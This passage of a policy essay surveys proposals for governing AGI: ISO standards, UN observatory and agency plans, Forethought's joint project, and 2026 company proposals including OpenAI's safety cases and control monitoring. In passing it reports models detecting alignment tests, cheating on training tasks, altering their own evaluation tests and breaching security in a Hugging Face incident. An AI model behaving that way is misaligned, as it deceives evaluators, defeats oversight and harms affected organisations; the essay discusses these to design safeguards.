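| Risk management (23894) | Not on the list | Published in 2023 |
| Management system (42001) | Not on the list | Published in 2023 |
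| Controllability (8200) | Not on the list | Published by 2024 |
| Impact assessment (42005) | Not on the list | Published in 2025 |
| Test or threshold for general ability | Not on the list | None |

This record supports the first part of Cihon's argument. SC 42 has moved from definitions to risk, control and management, countries have adopted its best-known standard unchanged, and participation has widened to include OpenAI. The second part has also held up, because the committee has no standard that limits dangerous capabilities or specifies when a developer must stop training.

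One reason, according to a comment apparently written by Cihon under O'Keefe and colleagues' post, is that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else, so they have trouble influencing the leaders. A committee can standardise a safety test once several laboratories have used it and agree that it works, but it is much less likely to invent one for a system that only one laboratory has built. The commenter suggested a dedicated body for AI safety standards, perhaps hosted by the Joint Development Foundation, which now hosts Appia.

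O'Keefe and colleagues wanted researchers to examine whether a new body was necessary. They support using standards but list several drawbacks: industry employees are heavily represented, the process is slow, the public has little say and many standards cost hundreds of dollars to read. ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51-page ISO 42001, a trivial amount for an AI company but a nuisance for a citizen who wants to know what a certificate means.

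Governments have commercial reasons to take part. If an international standard matches a country's existing rules, its companies can sell abroad without redesigning their products, and they may earn money from patents that the standard requires others to use. Cihon cited the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which the Chinese company Huawei won support for its preferred method of encoding some signals. He expected similar competition over AI.

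In January 2024, China's industry ministry, MIIT, released a draft plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*. It called for China to write at least 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and participate in writing at least 20 international ones. It is unclear whether China met the international target. The draft doesn't define participation, so the count could include standards that Chinese experts only commented on as well as those they led.

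Leading a project would matter much more. China has one vote in SC 42, like every other member, but a country that proposes a standard nominates the project leader and is expected to supply a first draft or at least an outline. Other countries then debate a text that reflects the proposer's choices. They still have to approve the project and provide experts for it, so no country can write a standard alone.

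The one item in the Chinese plan that bears directly on AGI is a set of guidelines for testing AI's *tongyongxing*, which MIIT lists among the standards for testing and evaluation. The English translation uses "versatility", but the word can also mean generality. The draft doesn't specify which tasks the test would include or what score would count as general.

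## Proposals for a UN convention, certification system or agency for AGI

Several proposals would give a new international body the power to license developers or stop training runs, which standards committees such as SC 42 can't do. The Millennium Project has worked on the idea since 2023, and its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, chaired a panel that sent four recommendations to the UN General Assembly's president in 2025. Joel Christoph, a researcher at the European University Institute, has designed a complete agency. Forethought, a research organisation, instead suggests that a group of governments build AGI together.

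### The Millennium Project's study

In 2023, the Millennium Project defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, and that handles new and complex problems at least as well as people do. The code requirement would weaken a rule based on this definition, because a developer could keep a very capable model outside it by denying the model access to its own code. Glenn's slides of May 2026 loosen the definition by dividing AGI into three stages. "Early AGI" only has to equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, so it wouldn't count as AGI under the 2023 definition. Glenn notes that some people think it already exists. "Mid AGI", which could be two to five years away, can rewrite its own code, and "later AGI" is the transition to superintelligence.

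Phase 1 of the study, in 2023, collected the views of 55 experts and prominent figures from the US, China, the UK, Canada, the EU and Russia on 22 questions. The 55 included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Participants chose which questions to answer, and the Millennium Project took other people's views from their online statements. The aim was to raise the issues for discussion, and the experts disagreed widely. Yoshua Bengio thought superhuman AI might well be a few years away, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell expected that finding the missing ideas would take at least a decade, and making them work at the scale of AGI perhaps another decade.

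In Phase 2, the Millennium Project turned these views into 41 possible requirements, which it published in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). They describe a system with three levels:

- Developers would have to prove that an AGI was safe before they got a licence. They would submit its training material for audit and build in software that paused it if it did something unexpected.
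- Governments would issue the licences, arrange unannounced inspections and pass liability laws. They could cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders.
- A UN agency would certify each country's licensing procedure, watch for signs of superintelligence and write rules for how AGIs from different countries interact.

One participant compared this kind of arrangement to aviation, where each country licenses its own pilots and aircraft under international coordination. But the questions about requirements covered only nonmilitary AGI. Another participant asked how a civilian agency could control what armed forces do, and the study doesn't give a good answer.

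### What the survey can show

The Millennium Project tested the requirements in a *real-time Delphi* survey from 15 November to 31 December 2023. In a traditional Delphi survey, experts answer a series of questionnaires, each based on the results of the last. In the real-time version, they answer a single questionnaire, and can read other people's comments and change their answers as often as they like until the deadline.

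Published figures for the number of participants differ. The Millennium Project counted 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, of whom it says 229 answered at least one question and 113 answered none, but those two groups total 342. *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (Di Berardo, 2026) gives 225 participants, which equals 338 minus 113. *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* (Glenn) gives 299 from 47 countries. For the questions about governance models, the more useful figure is the number of people who answered each one, which ranged from 179 to 190.

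Participants rated each requirement, and the Millennium Project reported the share who gave it a 9 or 10. The highest share, 75%, was for the requirement that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent people from intervening. The second highest, 74%, was for the requirement that an AGI must always identify itself as AI. More than half of those who answered gave a 9 or 10 in the case of 21 of the 41 requirements.

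The summary of recommendations mixes popular requirements with unpopular ones. Its list for the UN begins with learning from how the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance, although the biological weapons treaty has no inspection system and could serve only as a warning. Only 28% rated this requirement 9 or 10, the lowest share for any requirement, and the summary does not show how little support it had.

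The survey also asked how effective five models of global governance would be:

| Model | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, which uses narrow AI systems to help monitor AGI | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to existing international bodies | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns, much as nobody owns the internet | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few centres under international supervision | 42% |
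| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

Even in a random sample of 180 people, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points, so these results don't establish a favourite. A UN agency did barely better than an AGI that nobody owns, although the two ideas are almost opposites. Most of the questions about requirements also assumed there would be a UN agency and covered only what it should certify.

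The Millennium Project recruited participants through its national branches and other contacts, not at random, and deliberately included diplomats, lawyers, futurists and ethicists as well as AI experts. About 39% were from Europe and 3% from Africa, and 76% of those who stated their gender were men. Their answers therefore can't show what AI experts in general believe.

A survey like this is much better at collecting ideas and objections. One participant supported a log of how people use an AGI, like an aircraft's flight recorder, because it would help to explain accidents. Another thought it would allow privacy violations. Although 57% gave 9 or 10 to making developers prove safety before they get a licence, several participants objected that nobody knows what would count as proof. The requirement may therefore be impossible to meet at present.

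Phase 3 produced five scenarios for the years to 2035. According to Di Berardo, they range from "Humanity Gets Lucky", in which countries cooperate early, to "Too Little, Too Late", in which institutions fail. Scenarios can help governments think about what might go wrong, but they are not forecasts.

### Four recommendations to the General Assembly

The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA) consists of the Assembly's former presidents. It can advise the UN but has no power over member states, and at its April 2025 meeting it was still hoping for observer status in the Assembly, according to its *Bratislava Declaration* (2025). In 2024 the Council called for a panel of AGI experts. Glenn chaired the panel, whose eight other members included Bengio, Russell and Lan Xue of China.

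The panel's report has seven pages of main text. Its Dutch edition is UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025). The panel defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks, and did not require it to edit code. All the panel's members thought AGI might well arrive this decade. They asked the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and to consider four proposals there.

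A *global AGI observatory* would track research and development and give member states early warning of dangers. The panel didn't say where the observatory would get its information. If it relied on published papers, it would have missed the unreleased model that OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. States would probably have to make companies report on their internal models and then pass that information to the observatory, even when it concerned their own leading companies.

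In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to set up two related mechanisms, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*, 2025). The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report before the first Dialogue, which the UN scheduled for 6–7 July 2026 in Geneva. At the launch, the Secretary-General told governments not to wait, saying that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say they and their people will have (United Nations, 2026).

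But this panel isn't an AGI observatory. Glenn's slides quote Bengio as regretting that it had no working group on AGI, although one group covered misalignment and related safety problems. Bengio said most members worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and some academics and industry-affiliated members resisted discussing more hypothetical risks. The General Assembly may therefore get good scientific advice on AI but not the early warnings Glenn's panel wanted.

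An *international certification system* would identify good practice and certify that developers build and use AGI safely. The panel's report doesn't explain how this system would work. The paragraph under the heading repeats an earlier sentence about the need for robust governance and never mentions certificates. The same paragraph appears in the English text quoted in dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), so the mistake didn't come from the Dutch translation. Glenn's article explains that assessors would verify that an AGI was aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive, and that its developer had built it securely.

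States would have to recognise the certificates and give assessors access to valuable secret models. The assessors would also need a test of an AGI's honesty, which would be hard to design. The panel itself cites a finding by Apollo Research, an AI safety group, that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often detected when it was being tested for alignment. A model that can detect a test could behave well until it is certified.

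A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves much of the detail to later agreements. The panel wanted this one to define levels of risk and match each to an international response, from standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskiest AGI. It would also set "red lines or tripwires" that developers mustn't cross. States would have to ratify the convention, pass laws to carry it out and agree on the levels, which would raise the same problems as triggers for a rule. By May 2026, Glenn's slides mentioned work on a draft treaty led by José Villalobos of the Future of Life Institute, a member of the panel. The draft comes from outside government, so states would still have to adopt it as a basis for negotiation.

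The panel's fourth proposal was a feasibility study for a UN agency for AGI, though it is often described as a proposal for the agency itself. The panel noted suggestions for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks how countries use nuclear material, and warned that AGI would be far more complex to govern. A study needs little from states beyond a mandate and some money, while an agency would need much more, including powers of inspection. In slides from May 2026, Glenn proposed a UN resolution to form a "Committee of the Willing" that would carry out the study.

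The special session on AGI has also made slow progress. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the Assembly's president had the report. Glenn (2025) writes in *Mini Trip Report* that he met the new president, Annalena Baerbock, that September and that briefings for member states were being arranged. Fucsko (2026), in *A Necessary Precaution*, discusses an open letter issued through the Club of Rome, a think tank, that also called for a session. Only member states can put the idea into effect, yet a year after the report came out, Glenn's slides still listed a request from them as something to discuss.

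### Christoph's proposed agency

The panel left the design of an agency to a later study. Christoph (2024) had already proposed a detailed design in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a report for the Future of Life Institute. IAIGO would enforce a worldwide ban on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international research programme, and oversee the use of AGI so that every country benefits.

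For the purposes of the ban, Christoph defines AGI as AI that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level in multiple domains, and adds two thresholds that are supposed to distinguish it from narrow AI. One is computing power above 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly the full theoretical speed of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The other is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the limit comes to

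$$1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

This is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Before Christoph's report came out, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained with about 440 times this many operations on more than 16,000 H100s. The thresholds could help inspectors decide where to look, but they are almost no help in determining whether a system is AGI.

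IAIGO would keep a global registry of powerful chips and monitor how companies used them. Inspectors would visit high-risk sites every quarter and others every year, and 30% of inspections would be unannounced. A company caught developing AGI without permission would immediately lose access to computing power and could face fines, trade restrictions and criminal prosecution. In an emergency, the chair of the executive council and two deputies could order the shutdown of a dangerous AGI, and the full council would review the order within 48 hours.

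Before release, an AGI would have to pass tests showing that it obeys every shutdown command, gives understandable explanations for 95% of its decisions and respects its ethical constraints in more than 99.99% of 10,000 scenarios. Most of the proposals lack pass marks like these. The ethics test allows no failures, since a single failure would give exactly 99.99%. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the system was that reliable, because testers would need about 30,000 independent scenarios without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases. This calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the system doesn't behave differently when tested. A system that did meet the standard could still break its constraints nearly 100 times a day if it made a million decisions daily.

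The voting rules also need work. Countries with advanced AI would each get 100 basic votes, and others would get 50 or 25. Private companies and civil society groups would share another 200. Critical decisions would require a two-thirds majority, but no member or coalition could have more than 40% of the votes. Taken literally, this cap would prevent any coalition from being large enough to pass a critical decision. Christoph presumably means to limit permanent blocs, but the agency would then have to decide which countries belong to one.

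Christoph criticises the vetoes in the UN Security Council for causing deadlock and gives IAIGO no vetoes. Yet the agency would rely on the Council for support against states that refused to comply. The US and China, where companies build most of the leading models, are permanent members of the Council, and either could veto measures against itself.

The plan would take five to seven years. If work had begun when Christoph finished the report in late 2024, IAIGO would reach full operation between 2029 and 2031.

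### The nuclear, physics and ozone models

Christoph bases IAIGO partly on three successful institutions: the IAEA, the physics laboratory CERN and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. They do very different things, and only the IAEA sends inspectors into other people's facilities.

| Institution | What it checks | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material, and the sites where countries keep or use it | Countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the five nuclear powers inside it could limit inspections to sites of their choice |
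| CERN | Nothing outside its own laboratory | Any country could stay out and build its own accelerators |
| Montreal Protocol | National figures for the production and trade of listed chemicals | Any country could decline to join, but members would restrict trade with it in those chemicals |

The IAEA is the closest model for a ban. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material, seal containers and compare what they find with a country's accounts. For AI, the best equivalent to nuclear material would be large computing clusters. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, which casts doubt on Christoph's argument that AGI development requires no rare materials or centralised facilities, at least for the most advanced models. If Christoph were right, IAIGO's plan to find secret projects by tracking chips would not work.

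The comparison with uranium fails after training because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied. Stealing a model leaves the original on its owner's computers, so nothing is missing as it would be after a theft of uranium, and the thief can make as many copies as the available chips can run. An inspection system for AI would therefore have to prevent theft as well as find undeclared training. Glenn adds that uranium can't rewrite its own atomic code and isn't smarter than the people who manage it.

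A less obvious problem is that the IAEA checks countries without nuclear weapons most closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stops these countries from getting such weapons. It requires them to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but doesn't require this of the five recognised nuclear powers. An AGI agency that worked this way would inspect Brazil and Finland thoroughly but let the US and China choose what to show. It would miss most of the risk, because the most capable models are in the countries that could refuse inspections.

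CERN, which European governments founded in 1954, is a model for shared research but not for enforcement. Christoph praises its openness and shared ownership. Openness works for particle physics because few people can make money or weapons from a new measurement, but a joint AGI laboratory would have to keep its most important product, the trained model, secret. IAIGO would also have to stop rival AGI projects, while CERN has never had to stop anyone else from doing physics.

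The Montreal Protocol changed what companies everywhere could make. Christoph attributes its success to firm deadlines, money for developing countries and the ability to adjust as the science changed. It also had two advantages that AI lacks. Chemists could identify the banned substances by formula, whereas people can dispute whether an AI system is general enough to count as AGI. Industry could also replace those substances with other chemicals that cooled refrigerators just as well. The Future of Life Institute's controllable "Tool AI" might be this kind of substitute for a hospital that wants to screen for cancer, but probably not for a government that wants a military advantage, because the government wants the dangerous ability itself.

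The treaty's trade restrictions are more useful to copy. They gave reluctant countries a reason to join without inspectors forcing them to. Forethought's plan uses the same kind of pressure.

### Building AGI jointly

Governments could also try to have a single AGI developer instead of setting rules for many. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that would build AGI, and eventually superintelligence, while its members banned frontier training outside the project. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress, and the author supports it only tentatively.

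The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which make essential parts of the chip supply chain. The project would pay one or more existing companies to do the work and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The resulting lead is meant to let the project slow down or pause at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

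Other countries could buy a stake, and Forethought would encourage China to join. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other countries.

The US would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% between them and countries in good standing 10%, with 23% for sale to other countries and companies. Votes depend on shares, so the US could take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, require two-thirds of the votes. In Forethought's summary they also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty leaves out this second condition. Without it, the US could take major decisions alone too if companies bought the whole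 23%, because companies can own shares but can't vote. The US would then have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, or 67.5%.

The plan has physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and every founder would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and they could unlock the model only if two-thirds of them agreed. Forethought isn't sure this kind of encryption is technically feasible.

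A joint project would still need definitions. Members would need permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations outside the project. Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which is far more demanding than the "most" in OpenAI's Charter. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had achieved AGI. The decision would matter because members would have to replace the interim treaty within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first.

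Forethought lists the drawbacks by comparing the project with the three main alternatives:

| Alternative | Drawbacks of a joint project by comparison |
|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | More bureaucracy, which could let competitors overtake it or lead to incompetence and even an AI takeover; harder to keep secrets among more parties |
| Private companies under regulation | More centralised power, which someone could abuse; less innovation |
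| A global project led by the UN | Less legitimacy; less chance of including China, which could lead to a race or conflict |

The author worries mainly that the arrangement would be so unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that power would be more concentrated than with well-regulated private companies. Forethought also concedes that the founding group would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks this may be the only feasible way to give more than one country a say.

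The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought would gladly accept that in return for more control over its development. The trade is reasonable if the project really has a monopoly. If China stayed out and kept up, the members would have sped up AGI without gaining time to make it safe.

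## Standards proposed by AI companies and governments in 2026

Most of the plans for a UN agency came from people outside the companies that build the most capable models. In 2026, those companies began to publish their own plans. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both said the world should be able to slow AI development down. By the end of November, OpenAI wanted AI companies to agree on a limit to how capable their systems become.

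### Calls for a way to slow down

In early June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was doing a growing share of the company's engineering and research, and argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. A pause would require several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

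Anthropic didn't propose an international organisation, and it thought that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a pause by several, because it would mainly change which company was ahead. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* incorrectly presented Anthropic's position as support for an international watchdog and for slowing down unilaterally.

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI called for an international body to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk, in *Built for broad benefit* by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). One of the body's goals would be to let the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety research and society could keep up.

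Anthropic pointed out that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met. Neither company specified any of these. Until somebody does, a developer can support having the option to pause while always denying that it is time to use it.

The companies were more specific about US law, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to block a model. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on what the state laws have in common, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, as the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint could not block models. Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic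 Governance of Frontier AI*, Anthropic wants a testing system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block a model that failed or reverse its release.

In the *Financial Times* in July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. The penalty for breaking the rules would therefore be loss of access, as in Forethought's plan, which could influence a country that depends on American models but would do little to restrain a developer that has its own.

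AI company employees added their own request on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They left open when those tools should be used.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis made the most complete proposal of the summer on 14 July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested that the US set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. FINRA is a nonprofit funded by the firms it regulates and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*).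 AI companies would similarly fund most of the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The body would work as follows:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold score on each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and the organisation that built it is a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release.
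3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that concern national security.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, the US makes them compulsory, and a frontier model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the US market.

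The rules could apply to models from any country, open or closed, but models below the thresholds would be exempt. Hassabis expects AGI within a few years and defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. His standards body would not have to decide whether a model met that definition, because the benchmarks would determine which models it examines.

Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter and replace any that have become too easy. This is an advantage over the slow procedure at ISO and IEC. The new body would at first consult the companies about its tests, and later develop secret tests of its own.

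But a benchmark threshold has to specify the harness, because GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very different under two different harnesses. Hassabis expects companies to want the prestige of being a Frontier Lab, and he may be right while the review is voluntary. Once failing it could shut a company out of the US market, a developer close to the threshold would have a good reason to score just below it.

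The review also comes late, shortly before release, and would miss a model that a company kept for internal use. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted, which could cover such models. Hassabis mentions this as a later option but doesn't specify how much danger would justify it or who would order it.

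President Trump signed an executive order that set up an officially voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, argues that it worked as a licensing system in practice. The administration withdrew public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies, apparently at the government's request. According to the essay, nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Hassabis's proposed body would at least have a defined protocol for its assessments, so companies could know what they had to pass.

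Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026, according to Deutscher. On 15 September, Geo News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. OpenAI was still proposing common limits for AI development in late November, so the three companies had evidently not agreed on them by then.

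Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Hassabis's plan partly addresses this objection by exempting weaker models and giving open-source developers a place on the board. The objection applies most in the plan's first years, when a new competitor that reached the thresholds would face tests that its established rivals had helped design.

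### OpenAI's plan for international standards

On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI called for mandatory US safety requirements based on what models can do, with common tests and independent assessments. The requirements would apply only to the few well-funded companies with the most capable systems. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks and another to regulate AI auditors. In the meantime, OpenAI would work on voluntary standards with other companies. Internationally, it wanted compatible ways to decide when development should slow or stop.

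OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September and covers the international part. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks the US to lead global standards for self-improving AI*, the US would lead, and the standards work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies. The plan would build on a network of AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, but not China.

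The standards would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to adopt them into law. OpenAI compares this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their authority. The aviation comparison is a little selective, because an airline can't fly passengers in an aircraft that no authority has certified, and this certification gives the shared standards much of their force.

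OpenAI chose a different route even though it already takes part in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. CAISI and the institutes could work faster than a committee in which every member country has a vote. But a standard they agreed on would start with less international legitimacy, and most countries would have had no part in writing it.

OpenAI wants the standards to cover three areas:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), and how much research AI does autonomously inside a company;
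- how people oversee automated research, including which processes should trigger immediate human review;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

None of the three is a level at which development must stop, although less than two weeks earlier Lehane had asked for international agreement on one. Common measurements would make such a level easier to agree on later, but by themselves they would only let governments track how fast RSI was approaching.

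### What a measure of RSI would have to capture

Anthropic's June report illustrates how hard the first area is, because it contains several measures of how much AI contributes to the company's work.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code that AI writes | Over 80% in May 2026, up from under 10% before February 2025 | Counts lines, however trivial |
| Code that a typical engineer adds per day | Eight times as much as in 2024 | Measures quantity, so it overstates productivity |
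| Employees' estimates of their own output | About four times what it would be without AI (median of 130 people) | People may overestimate the benefit |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 52-fold in April 2026, compared with threefold a year earlier | Depends on how inefficient the original program was |
| Choice of the next step in research | AI's choice beat the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases | The cases were ones in which the researcher had taken a detour |

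On a second set of 127 cases, in which the researcher had chosen well, the AI models did better only about 20% of the time. A regulator could therefore get very different impressions of Anthropic's progress depending on which measure it used.

A large speed-up in one activity can also mean a small one overall. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, which one can write as

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

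- *p* is the share of the original work that AI speeds up.
- *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.
- *S* is the speed-up of the whole job.

If writing code took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would become only 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625) ≈ 1.8 times faster. To reach the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the original work, even if it did that part instantly. A standard that measured code would therefore be triggered too early, while one that measured only finished generations of models might be triggered too late. Reporting several measures, including how long people still spend on each stage of research, seems best.

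The second area is human review, which has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because AI produces code faster than people can check it. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website, so it is useful, but a company could be tempted to count it towards a duty of oversight. A standard would have to specify whether approving an AI-written summary counts as reviewing the work. It would also have to limit mandatory review to a few important moments, such as when an AI agent changes the tests used to evaluate it, because requiring review of every experiment would probably turn it into a formality.

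Incident reporting is the easiest of the three to standardise, because it depends on events rather than on a model's abilities. Lehane had already proposed that a company be required to give prompt written notice to an affected organisation if a model, during development or evaluation, bypassed that organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This rule would cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face without requiring anyone to decide whether the agents responsible were AGI, but companies would report only after the harm had occurred.

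### Altman at the Security Council

Altman took the proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting France had convened. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman wanted common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

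Altman went further than the written plan on training. He said companies shouldn't train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, and that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a case that leaves a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be very strong by the standards of current AI research. To be usable, a standard would have to state how much risk may remain, as the Future of Life Institute's Tier 2 does. Otherwise it would forbid all frontier training.

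Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, though his promise concerns only company policy.

### Safety cases before training

Five days later, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for making the kind of case Altman had described. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

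*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI releases AI training safety guidelines"), by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises the guidelines in detail. The safety case has to cover three kinds of protection. Training should discourage bad behaviour, for example by finding and fixing practice tasks that a model can win by cheating. Containment should keep the model inside a secure test environment, with records that nobody can alter. Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour as they happen.

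OpenAI's procedure then has several steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, and each of them can veto the run.
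4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.
5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan for pausing all the runs affected.

After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause and publish its conclusions. The guidelines also make a senior leader directly responsible for each run's safety case and include this in performance reviews.

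This is the most concrete of OpenAI's proposals, and unlike Hassabis's review, it applies during training. The automatic pause is especially useful because it takes effect without anyone having to argue for it. The vetoes are less reassuring, since everyone who holds one works for OpenAI and may have spent months on the model. The dissenting report only partly solves this problem. The guidelines require auditors to have enough access to verify the case, but don't give them a veto.

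On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The protocols provide for a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to resolve disputes. An assessor who can examine the monitoring system and talk to the people who run it should learn much more than one who only tests the finished model. But the arrangement is voluntary, and OpenAI's competitors have no duty to copy it.

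### Limits on how capable AI becomes

In late November, OpenAI went from proposing procedures to proposing limits on AI models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, as the shared measure. According to *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026), companies would agree on common limits and could keep scaling up their models only if they met benchmarks for safety and control.

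Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the examiner looks at the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

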